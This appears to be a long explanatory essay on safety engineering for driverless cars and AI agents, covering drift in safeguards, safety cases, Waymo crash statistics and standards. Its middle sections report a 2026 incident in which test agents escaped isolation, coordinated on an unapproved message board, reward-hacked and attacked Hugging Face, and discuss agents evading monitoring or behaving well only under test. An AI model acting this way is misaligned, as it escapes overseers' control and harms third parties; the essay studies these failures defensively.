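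When several safeguards weaken together, the overall risk can rise much more than the miss rate of any one of them. Suppose code review, monitoring and the restrictions on the agent each miss 10 per cent of dangerous changes, independently of one another. One dangerous change in 1,000 then gets past all three. If each safeguard comes to miss 20 per cent, eight in 1,000 get through. A manager who looked at each safeguard separately would see its miss rate double, although the share of dangerous changes getting past all three had risen eightfold.

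Growing use of agents adds to the drift. The study cites an Anthropic report in which people reviewed roughly 30 summaries of agent activity a week. If the automatic filters passed on 100 cases a week, reviewers working at that rate could read 30 per cent of them. If the company tripled its use of agents without hiring more reviewers, the share would fall to 10 per cent.

*Model swap discontinuity* arises suddenly, when a company upgrades the model but has adjusted its monitors to the old model's mistakes. Even excellent monitoring records from before the change may be little guide to how well the monitors work afterwards. Carlucci and colleagues see a particular risk when staff receive a new model before the company has finished testing it. A cautious company would test the monitors with each new model, just as the car's manufacturer should remeasure its detector's errors after retraining,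 but competitors may not take the time to do this.

The braking controller is an example of *codebase saturation*, in which agents read the existing code before adding to it, so their earlier choices gradually become the standard for judging later ones. If agents replaced 2 per cent of a company's tests every week, chosen at random, only about 35 per cent of the original human-written tests would remain after a year. An agent that tends to overlook a certain kind of fault would then have written most of the tests meant to catch it. The manufacturer could prevent the worst effects by keeping some tests, such as the one for the 21-metre limit, where no agent can edit them.

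In the fourth pattern, *rationale-anchored review*, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation of its code before reading the code itself. The reviewer then tends to check whether the code does what the agent intended, and may not ask whether the intention was right. This can happen even to careful reviewers with plenty of time. The effect resembles the way wrong suggestions misled radiologists, but Carlucci and colleagues did not measure its strength for code. A company could measure this by planting faulty changes and showing the explanation to only half of the reviewers.

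The study used only public documents, and the researchers did not observe anyone at work. FRAM is meant to describe how people actually do a job, which often differs from the written procedure. The four patterns are therefore predictions about what could happen, not evidence that safeguards have weakened at any particular company. Language models suggested some of the candidate patterns. The researchers dropped two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem.

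Companies could test the predictions with figures they probably already have. Carlucci and colleagues suggest recording the time from an alarm to an intervention, the number and age of exceptions to the rules, and the number of agent-written changes per available reviewer. They propose that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker. If the exceptions and the reviewers' workload stayed level for a year while the use of agents grew, that would be evidence against correlated drift at that company.

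### A checklist for the control loop

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, offer a more general aid. They take a simple control loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI system, and consider how the AI could make each part of the loop inadequate. Their examples include:

| Part of the loop | How people could lose control |
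|---|---|
| Rules for choosing commands | Staff know they should shut the system down, but the business has come to depend on it |
| Process model | Staff think the system is less capable than it is, so they choose safeguards that are too weak |
| Controlled process | The system has goals its designers did not intend, and obeys commands only when they do not interfere |
| Command channel | The system rejects a genuine command by treating the sender as an impostor |

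In the fourth step of an STPA, an analyst can use the list as prompts for writing loss scenarios. Barrett and colleagues also arranged their table in reverse, from characteristics of AI to their effects, for people who write rules for AI and want to remove a cause before it does harm.

Several of the scenarios do not require the AI to work against anyone. A company might relax its rules after a year without incidents, although that may have been luck. Staff can also overestimate a system and give it work it cannot do.

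An AI may refuse a dangerous command because it understands the situation better than its controllers. For example, the driverless car might ignore a remote assistant's answer "proceed" because a child is standing in front of it. An assistant who cannot see the child could not tell this apart from a car that has stopped obeying. Designers who want to keep control therefore need the system to report why it refused, and a way to check that reason independently of the system.

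The researchers tried the list on a hypothetical agent that reads chat messages for an intelligence agency and reports possible bomb threats. They found the list easy to use and many of its entries relevant. This is weak evidence, because they wrote the list themselves and did not compare it with other methods, as they acknowledge.

They also state that it applies to only one simple type of control system, and only while that system is in operation. It leaves out groups of interacting agents, systems that modify their own training, and arrangements where an AI does the controlling or nobody is clearly in charge. The manufacturer could use it for a single agent that maintains the braking code, but not for a team of agents or an agent that helps to train its successor.

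### How agents affect one another

*Safety Cases* (2024) proposes a way for developers to argue that an AI system is safe enough. They would first assess whether each small part of the system, such as an agent and the program that monitors it, could cause an unacceptable outcome without meaningful help from the other parts. They would then assess what the parts could cause together. This second step becomes more important as a company runs more agents, because agents can make the same mistakes, react to one another's work and exchange information.

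An agent that reviews another agent's work will catch fewer faults if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 changes a week and introduces a serious fault in 20 of them. A reviewing agent that missed 10 per cent of these faults would let two through each week. A reviewer that used the same model as the first agent and missed 60 per cent would let 12 through. These figures are invented, but the shared mistakes that Kim, Garg and colleagues found make such an overlap plausible.

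Agents can also get caught in a loop. For example, one agent might add servers whenever a website becomes slow, while another switches off idle servers to save money. New servers are idle for their first few minutes, so the second agent switches them off and the first adds more. Both agents follow their instructions correctly, but the company keeps paying for new servers and the website stays slow. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the loop.

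Communication between agents can make a rare behaviour common. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance, in each run, of discovering a way of working that its developers did not intend. An engineer who ran a single agent 500 times would have about a 61 per cent chance of never seeing it. Among 1,200 agents running at once, the chance that at least one discovers it is about 70 per cent. Only one or two agents are likely to be affected if they cannot communicate, but one discovery may reach all 1,200 if they can.

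Analysts can more practically model how a large group of agents might communicate by looking for places where many agents can leave and read information, including places that nobody built for that purpose, than by drawing every possible link between agents. A diagram of every link among 1,200 agents would need 719,400 lines, too many for anyone to examine, but a shared message board needs only 1,200 connections to let every agent reach every other.

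### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of several models with reduced safeguards, in an environment designed to isolate them from the internet. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

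METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of those agents later took part in the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*.

Several parts of the test setup contributed to the incident. Reducing the safeguards is sensible in this kind of test, because testers cannot measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to attack anything. But it left OpenAI more dependent on isolating the agents, as Uber's one-second wait had left the test car dependent on an alert operator. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that guardrails the company already uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI was judging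 its own product after the event, but if it is right, it had a suitable safeguard and was not using it where the agents had the most freedom to do harm.

The agents also shared an internal service for managing software packages, which became a link between them. An engineer who modelled the evaluation as 1,200 separate tests would have left out that link.

The test's scoring was also part of the system. According to *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* in War on the Rocks, OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score in a way its designers did not intend, and to reasoning about the evaluation itself. Scoring in this kind of test therefore influences what the agents do as well as measuring it.

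Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour first emerged more than two months before the incident, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. In STPA's terms, there was feedback, but it did not lead to the necessary command in time.

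Some agents refused to join, and War on the Rocks quotes one that called the effort "clearly infrastructure hacking". Others among the 500 or so that took no part may never have had the opportunity. The refusals show that similar agents in a similar situation do not always behave alike. But they did not prevent the attack, so developers should not rely on some agents objecting as a safeguard.

OpenAI asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the key events took place that week, but OpenAI's best opportunities to prevent the attack came in the two months before it. For most of that period, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account.

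Carlucci and colleagues' June study had identified late intervention as a danger, but its STPA and FRAM diagrams each contain a single coding agent. Barrett and colleagues excluded groups of agents. An analyst who followed either study exactly would have had no reason to ask what 1,200 agents might say to one another. STPA and FRAM do allow this question. In FRAM, the analyst could connect one agent's output to another agent's input through the shared service and ask who monitors that connection.

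Other cases from the same year show that response times can vary widely. In a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system, and staff contained the incident within an hour. In Australia, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines accessed non-public files on 18 June. The agency concerned, Services Australia, received no notice until 12 weeks later, on 10 September, and may not have known about the problem before then. Infosecurity Magazine, which describes both cases, recommends that companies record which documents and messages each agent read before it acted. Such records would also let investigators trace how a wrong idea spread from one agent to others.

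### Agents that adapt to their safeguards

FRAM assumes that variation comes from people and machines doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption would no longer hold if an agent adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring. Their four patterns can arise without such an agent, but an analyst who found only these patterns might think the company safer than it is.

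Figures that describe accidental errors can also be misleading when an agent chooses where to act. According to material that Carlucci and colleagues collected, OpenAI monitors about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic. This monitoring would cover about 999 in 1,000 harmful actions if they occurred at random, but none if an agent could tell which traffic was unmonitored and acted only there. The agents in the July incident did not do exactly this, but they were reasoning about how they were being tested, which suggests that designers should take the possibility seriously.

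STPA works somewhat better here because analysts can include deliberate acts in their loss scenarios. Barrett and colleagues include a scenario in which a system behaves well in tests and pursues other goals when it is less likely to be caught. Describing this scenario does not solve the problem, because safety engineers normally rely on tests to find out whether a safeguard works, and in this case the feedback from those tests may be false.

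Some critics consider safety engineering the wrong model for advanced AI because its methods help people manage very complicated machines, whereas they think the main danger would come from a system that resists control. The distinction is useful but less sharp than it seems, since a group of 1,200 agents is both complicated and capable of working around the limits placed on it.

Barrett and colleagues compare AI systems with large organisations. Engineers have applied STPA to companies in which one chief executive controls thousands of people whose combined abilities far exceed the executive's own. But employees cannot copy themselves, and they think at about the same speed as their managers. The researchers accept that AI may differ from people in its speed and in how widely it could deceive. They leave open whether their approach would work for systems much more capable than today's, for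 which there can be no evidence yet. They add that if the analysis showed that no arrangement could control a proposed system, that would be a good reason not to build it.

### Boundaries and operating conditions

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers begin by drawing a *system boundary* around the parts they are responsible for. If they draw it too narrowly, they overlook risks they should have dealt with, but if they draw it too widely, they become responsible for things they cannot influence. They also specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions under which they claim the system is safe. For the driverless car, this might be city streets at up to 50 km/h without snow.

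Long argues that it is unclear how to apply such methods to advanced AI, or whether they would work, because trying to apply them soon raises unsolved scientific questions. He says these are the questions of *agent foundations*, a field that studies what agents are and how they reason about a world they are part of.

It is hard to draw a system boundary around the coding agent, because an agent with internet access can bring new programs, websites and people into its work. A car's choice of route, by comparison, does not change the streets around it. Before July, an engineer at OpenAI would reasonably have placed Hugging Face's systems outside the boundary of the evaluation. The agent's operating conditions are also hard to state, because a user can ask for almost anything in ordinary language.

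Developers can impose an agent's operating conditions instead of predicting them. The manufacturer could allow its agent to edit only the braking code, with no internet access and no power to change the protected tests. An analyst could then draw a boundary around the system. *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* (Khlaaf, 2023) likewise includes an operational design domain for AI in its proposal for assessing risk. However, an imposed boundary depends on the safeguards that enforce it, and OpenAI's test environment was also supposed to be isolated. The analyst therefore has to treat failure of the boundary as a separate hazard.

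*Embedded agency as a lens on LLM systems* supports research on safeguards for language models, but raises a related doubt about whether anyone can give strong assurances about a system not designed for formal proof, or do so before advanced AI arrives. This is a serious objection to a company's claim that its agent is proven safe, but a weaker objection to looking for hazards, since finding an unmonitored connection is useful even if others remain.

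### Combining system analysis with tests of the model

Carlucci and colleagues present their methods as an addition to work on the model itself. Testing the model would not reveal that nobody has the authority to restrict its use, or that the reviewers have three times as much to read as last year. Work on the model is still needed because a diagram of the company cannot show whether the model has unintended goals. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI reached a similar view of its own incident, calling it a failure of alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) as much as of security. Its plan covers stronger protection for the research infrastructure, closer monitoring of the models' written reasoning, further alignment training and a central process for responding to incidents.

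Measurements from each kind of work can also be used in the other. Suppose tests show that the manufacturer's coding agent would need at least an hour to do serious damage, and a drill shows that staff take 45 minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent. That leaves a margin of at least 15 minutes. If the manufacturer then installs a model that works twice as fast, the damage could be complete in half an hour, 15 minutes before anyone stops the agent. Staff would still take 45 minutes, so the manufacturer would discover this only by repeating the comparison for the new model.

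## Testing the models against reality and using them in certification

The most direct way to check a safety model is to put the system into service and count the accidents. This takes a very long time for the worst accidents because they are so rare. Even careless human drivers, for example, seldom cause a fatal crash.

### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If F is the death rate per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, n must be large enough that cars as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. For any confidence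 level C,

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F),

which comes to about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' death rate is close to that of human drivers, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20 per cent. That would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. If the cars are safer than human drivers, deaths are rarer and the measurement takes even longer.

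Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, very close to the threshold. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit and killed by another car. Counting that death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. A regulator could leave it out because the Waymo car was hit from behind, but would then have to leave similar deaths out of the human rate too. The human rate is also a national figure that includes motorways and snowy roads, while Waymo's figures come from city streets in places with little snow. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

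### What the crash records show

Injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo publishes these rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row is based on about three crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo also reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

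The figures for human drivers are estimates. Many drivers do not report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The choice of streets affects the result more. Waymo's injury crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but it reports a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles. This is because it estimates that human drivers on the same streets have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

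IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from a research institute funded by American insurers, supports the general result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers overall and 35 per cent below in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, it was 4 per cent higher. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies, which do not have to publish their mileage.

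Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human drives an older car without automatic emergency braking, so the comparison with human drivers may mostly show the value of that braking. Insurance data partly answer this objection. A 25-million-mile study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that injury claims were 90 per cent lower than for recent car models, nearly the same as the 92 per cent reduction against all cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, raises another difficulty, which is that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger who could be hurt. This probably explains little of the result, because airbags also deploy in empty cars, and the rate of airbag deployments fell by as much as the injury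 rate.

Rear-end crashes fell least. Waymo counted 88 that caused an injury, where human drivers would have had 169. Its summary does not separate crashes in which the driverless car was struck from those in which it struck another vehicle. That distinction matters for the braking example, because a car that often stops needlessly is more likely to be hit from behind.

### What an update does to old evidence

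Waymo's totals combine every version of its software. The company says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few in each group for reliable statistics. Combining them is a sensible way to measure the effect of the service so far, but it does not separately measure the safety of the current version, which is the one passengers now ride with.

Miles driven before an update can still count as evidence if engineers can put an upper bound on how much the update raised the death rate. If they can show that it at most doubled the rate, 275 million death-free miles before the update support a limit of 2.18 deaths per 100 million miles afterwards. They would need 550 million death-free miles before the update to support the original limit of 1.09. Showing that the rate at most doubled is difficult, and depends on an analysis of the change rather than on the mileage.

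A fault in how Waymo's cars handled school buses shows that overall injury rates can miss a safety problem. According to the US road safety regulator NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that were stopping or had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights sometimes set off again too early. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. Waymo reported no collisions, so the fault did not appear in its injury rates.

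Waymo said that all its cars had the corrected software by 17 November. The Austin school district nevertheless reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its robotaxis from passing buses* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the correction. This could be true even if the new software is better, because more people were looking for violations and the fleet may have driven further. In the January case described earlier, the car did stop, but a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. Testing the corrected software without the remote assistants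 could not have shown how often they would make this mistake.

### When to believe a simulation

Since road testing is slow and updates are frequent, manufacturers rely heavily on simulation. They first have to show that the simulator reproduces real events that were not used to adjust it. They should also decide beforehand how large an error they will accept, because almost any simulator can pass if they choose the limit after seeing the results.

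A crash in Santa Monica, California, is very similar to the braking example. On 23 January 2026, a schoolgirl crossed between stopped vehicles into the path of a Waymo car travelling at 27 km/h. The car braked but still hit her, causing minor injuries, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Waymo said the car had slowed to under 10 km/h before the impact and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 23 km/h, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*.

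Investigators can check the car's speed against its recordings, but the human driver in the comparison exists only in a model. If both brake at 7 metres per second squared and the car hits her at 10 km/h, the claim implies that the human driver brakes about 0.3 seconds later than the car. Varying that delay by up to 0.15 seconds either way gives the human driver an impact speed between 17 and 27 km/h. The comparison also assumes that the human driver approaches at the same speed as the car. A driver who had slowed to 18 km/h because of the school and the stopped vehicles would have stopped before reaching her, even with the slower reaction. Waymo may therefore be right about reaction times, but it has not shown that 27 km/h was a suitable speed for that street.

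Engineers use a *sensitivity analysis* like this to find which assumptions they need to measure more carefully. In the braking example, they might know only that a wet road allows braking of between 4 and 7 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, with a half-second delay, the stopping distance is then between 21 and 31 metres. For a pedestrian 25 metres away, the simulator can predict either a safe stop or a crash, depending on the braking value it uses. To settle which is right, the engineers would need to measure the grip of the tyres, because a more detailed picture of the street would not narrow that range.

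Simulated sensors are harder to check. The National Academies use the term *sim-to-real shift* for the mismatch between simulated training data and what a system encounters after deployment, which can also make a simulated test misleading. Engineers can measure this mismatch by filming a real street, building the same scene in the simulator, and running the detector on both sets of images. They have to compare how long the misses last as well as how many there are, because a simulator that produces only brief misses will predict far too few crashes.

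Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Using real crashes makes the scenes realistic, but human crashes can't include the kinds of accident that only a driverless car would have, such as one caused by a detector that loses a pedestrian in plain view.

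### How a safety case joins the evidence

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the braking example, the main claim might be that the car is acceptably safe on city streets at up to 50 km/h without snow. The manufacturer would divide this into smaller claims and attach evidence to each:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector finds visible pedestrians soon enough | Labelled video from the streets where the car will drive |
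| The controller brakes in time if its list is correct | Calculations and simulation |
| The brakes can deliver the braking the controller expects | Tests on wet and dry tracks |
| Nobody can alter the software without detection | Attempted break-ins by specialists |
| A remote assistant's mistake cannot cancel braking | A search through every state of the car |

The car could still be unsafe even if all five claims were true, because "soon enough" in the first row may be too late for the controller in the second. The manufacturer therefore also needs to claim that each part meets the next part's assumptions, and to support that claim with separate evidence, such as a comparison of the parts' contracts.

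Arguments also fail when the evidence covers less than the claim. Video filmed in summer may support a claim about summer, but the claim in the table is not limited to one season. An argument may also treat two safeguards as independent because different teams built them, although both depend on the same camera. It can also omit a hazard. If the manufacturer is 99 per cent confident of each of the five claims, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5 per cent. A 10 per cent chance that the analysts have overlooked a serious hazard would be a larger doubt, and further testing of the five claims would hardly reduce it.

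A reviewer can look for these gaps by trying to describe an accident that could happen even if every claim in the argument were true. The reviewer should come from outside the project, because the people who wrote the argument have reasons to find it convincing.

Waymo says that it assesses every new version against set criteria before release, and that its safety case explains why this process is adequate. After release, it uses the crash record to check the process. If the company followed that process in August 2025, the version with the school bus fault passed it. The company should ask which claim in its safety case was false and whether other claims have the same weakness, though one fault does not discredit the whole method. A safety case is harder to construct for AI agents, because their boundaries and operating conditions are much less clear than a car's.

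### What the standards require

Manufacturers usually build a safety case around published standards. These are the main ones for cars and aircraft with learned components:

| Standard | Subject | Requirements on interactions |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Faults in vehicle electronics and software | Analysis of failures that share a cause or spread; communication with security teams |
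| ISO 21448 (2022) | Vehicle hazards that arise without a fault | Analysis of sensing limits and foreseeable misuse by people; does not cover attacks |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Vehicle security | Rating of attacks by their effects, including injury; communication with safety teams |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Learned components in vehicles | Requirements for the component that follow from the safety of the vehicle |
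| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Driverless vehicles and similar products | One safety case for the machine, its software, the people around it and its upkeep |
| ARP4761A (2023) | Safety assessment of aircraft | A search for shared causes across all the aircraft's systems |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI and functional safety in any industry | None, because it is a technical report that gives guidance only |

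ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 require safety and security teams to exchange information but do not require them to analyse the system jointly. In the braking example, the two teams could meet this requirement by telling each other how the controller verifies each list of pedestrians and how long the check takes, without deciding what the car should do when the check fails.

Joint analysis is better established for the other two pairs. ISO 21448 requires engineers to consider how a person might misunderstand or misuse a function that works as designed. ARP4761A, from the engineering society SAE, has analysts check each aircraft compartment for events that could affect everything in it, such as a loss of cooling air, and look for errors common to redundant computers, including software errors. UL 4600 covers all three pairs in one argument, but it sets no pass mark and leaves the details of security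 to other standards. None of these standards requires a joint computational model of the kind Farahmand recommends.

Aviation has the strictest numerical target. A failure that could destroy an aircraft must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence through flying alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Aircraft engineers therefore depend on analysis, redundancy and strict control of how software is written. Learned components fit poorly into this system because nobody writes out the rules they follow. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been drafting a separate process for them, ARP6983. EASA, the European regulator, published detailed proposals on trustworthy AI for comment in late 2025. ISO and IEC have been working on a specification with requirements to follow their 2024 report,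 which set none.

A published standard also does not bind everyone. In the United States, a manufacturer can put a driverless car on the road without showing a federal regulator that the car meets UL 4600.

### The National Academies' findings

The 2025 report by the National Academies concludes that current learned components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems. They make too many errors, partly because training reduces the average error, which can mean accepting more errors in rare cases to reduce errors in common ones. The report recommends that developers list the situations a system will encounter and set a separate accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm. A pedestrian detector would then have to meet its target for night conditions even if it found nearly all pedestrians during the day.

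The committee also finds that the rest of the system has to allow for uncertainty. If a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and try again. This requires the detector to report a confidence level that is *calibrated*, meaning that identifications made with 99 per cent confidence are correct 99 per cent of the time. Calibration needs comparatively little data, but the data must resemble what the car will encounter in use.

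Restricting a system to the conditions it was built for gives only limited protection, because the system may rely on a learned component to recognise those conditions. Suppose a car is not meant to drive in fog, which affects 200 of 10,000 trips. If its fog detector catches 95 per cent of foggy trips and raises a false alarm on 3 per cent of clear ones, the car will make ten trips in fog and refuse 294 that it could have made safely.

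Developers can test whether a system notices unfamiliar objects only by using objects they have thought of. They have to assume that these resemble the unexpected objects the system will encounter over the next few years. Nobody can check that assumption before deployment, which limits what any certificate can mean. The committee suggests having separate teams write requirements and collect test data independently, since agreement between them is a sign that neither has overlooked much. But teams with similar experience may overlook the same things.

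The committee wants learned components that keep a verified level of accuracy in all the conditions where they operate. This is a reasonable research aim but a demanding condition for use, since the committee also says that perception will never be perfect. A car that slows down when its detector is unsure may be acceptably safe even if the detector falls short of the required accuracy. The committee's conclusions are expert judgements about the field, so they do not show whether a particular car is safe enough.

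### Monitoring a system in service

Some assumptions can only be checked in use, so the National Academies call for an "outer loop", in which developers detect new situations, collect data on them, retrain the component and adjust the rest of the system. For instance, a new kind of vehicle on the road might require changes to the planning software as well as the detector.

Crashes are too rare to guide this work. Waymo has had about three serious crashes in 271 million miles, or about one per 90 million miles. A version twice as dangerous would add only one more over that distance. Engineers need *leading indicators*, which are measurements that change before people get hurt. In the braking example, they could count how often the detector loses a pedestrian for more than three images. If the fleet normally records 2,000 such gaps a week, a 10 per cent rise is more than four times the usual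 random variation, so the engineers would notice it within a week.

Other useful indicators are the age of the images when they reach the controller, the number of needless hard stops, the number of remote assistance requests per car and the time assistants take to answer. Each should correspond to an assumption in the model, so that engineers know which part of the analysis to repeat when the indicator changes. Engineers also have to check that each indicator is related to danger. If near misses are no more common in the districts with the most gaps, the gaps may be harmless, or the car may be failing to record the near misses.

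The manufacturer should decide in advance which events will trigger a new analysis, such as an indicator outside its limit, a new city, a newly discovered attack, a change in what one program sends another, or any accident that the model treats as impossible. The manufacturer also needs a temporary measure to use until a permanent solution is ready. In 2026, Waymo recalled software that could slow the car and then drive it into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA reports that, while the company worked on a remedy, it restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps, and that every affected car had these changes by 20 April. The changes did not completely solve the problem, and floods stranded Waymo cars in San Francisco that November. Waymo also paused its motorway service in May because its cars had difficulties around construction sites, although federal records showed no such incident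 in Phoenix. A leading indicator should work this way, even though the company loses income and nobody can identify a particular accident that the pause prevented.

Outsiders have much less information. IIHS concludes that the federal reporting system is not good enough for continuous monitoring as driverless fleets grow. Koopman, quoted by Infobae, warns that public totals can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. The school bus violations support his warning, since local officials counted them but they would not have appeared in a table of crashes. Regulators could require every company to report its mileage by software version and a few leading indicators, defined the same way for all.

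To keep the model matched to the car, the manufacturer has to record which software version, hardware and conditions each piece of evidence came from. When the detector changes, engineers can then find every claim that depends on its error table, without repeating the brake tests. They can also run the old and new versions on the same recorded emergencies. If both give the same commands throughout, the old results probably still apply. Engineers have to simulate any other cases again, because the car would have moved differently from the recording.
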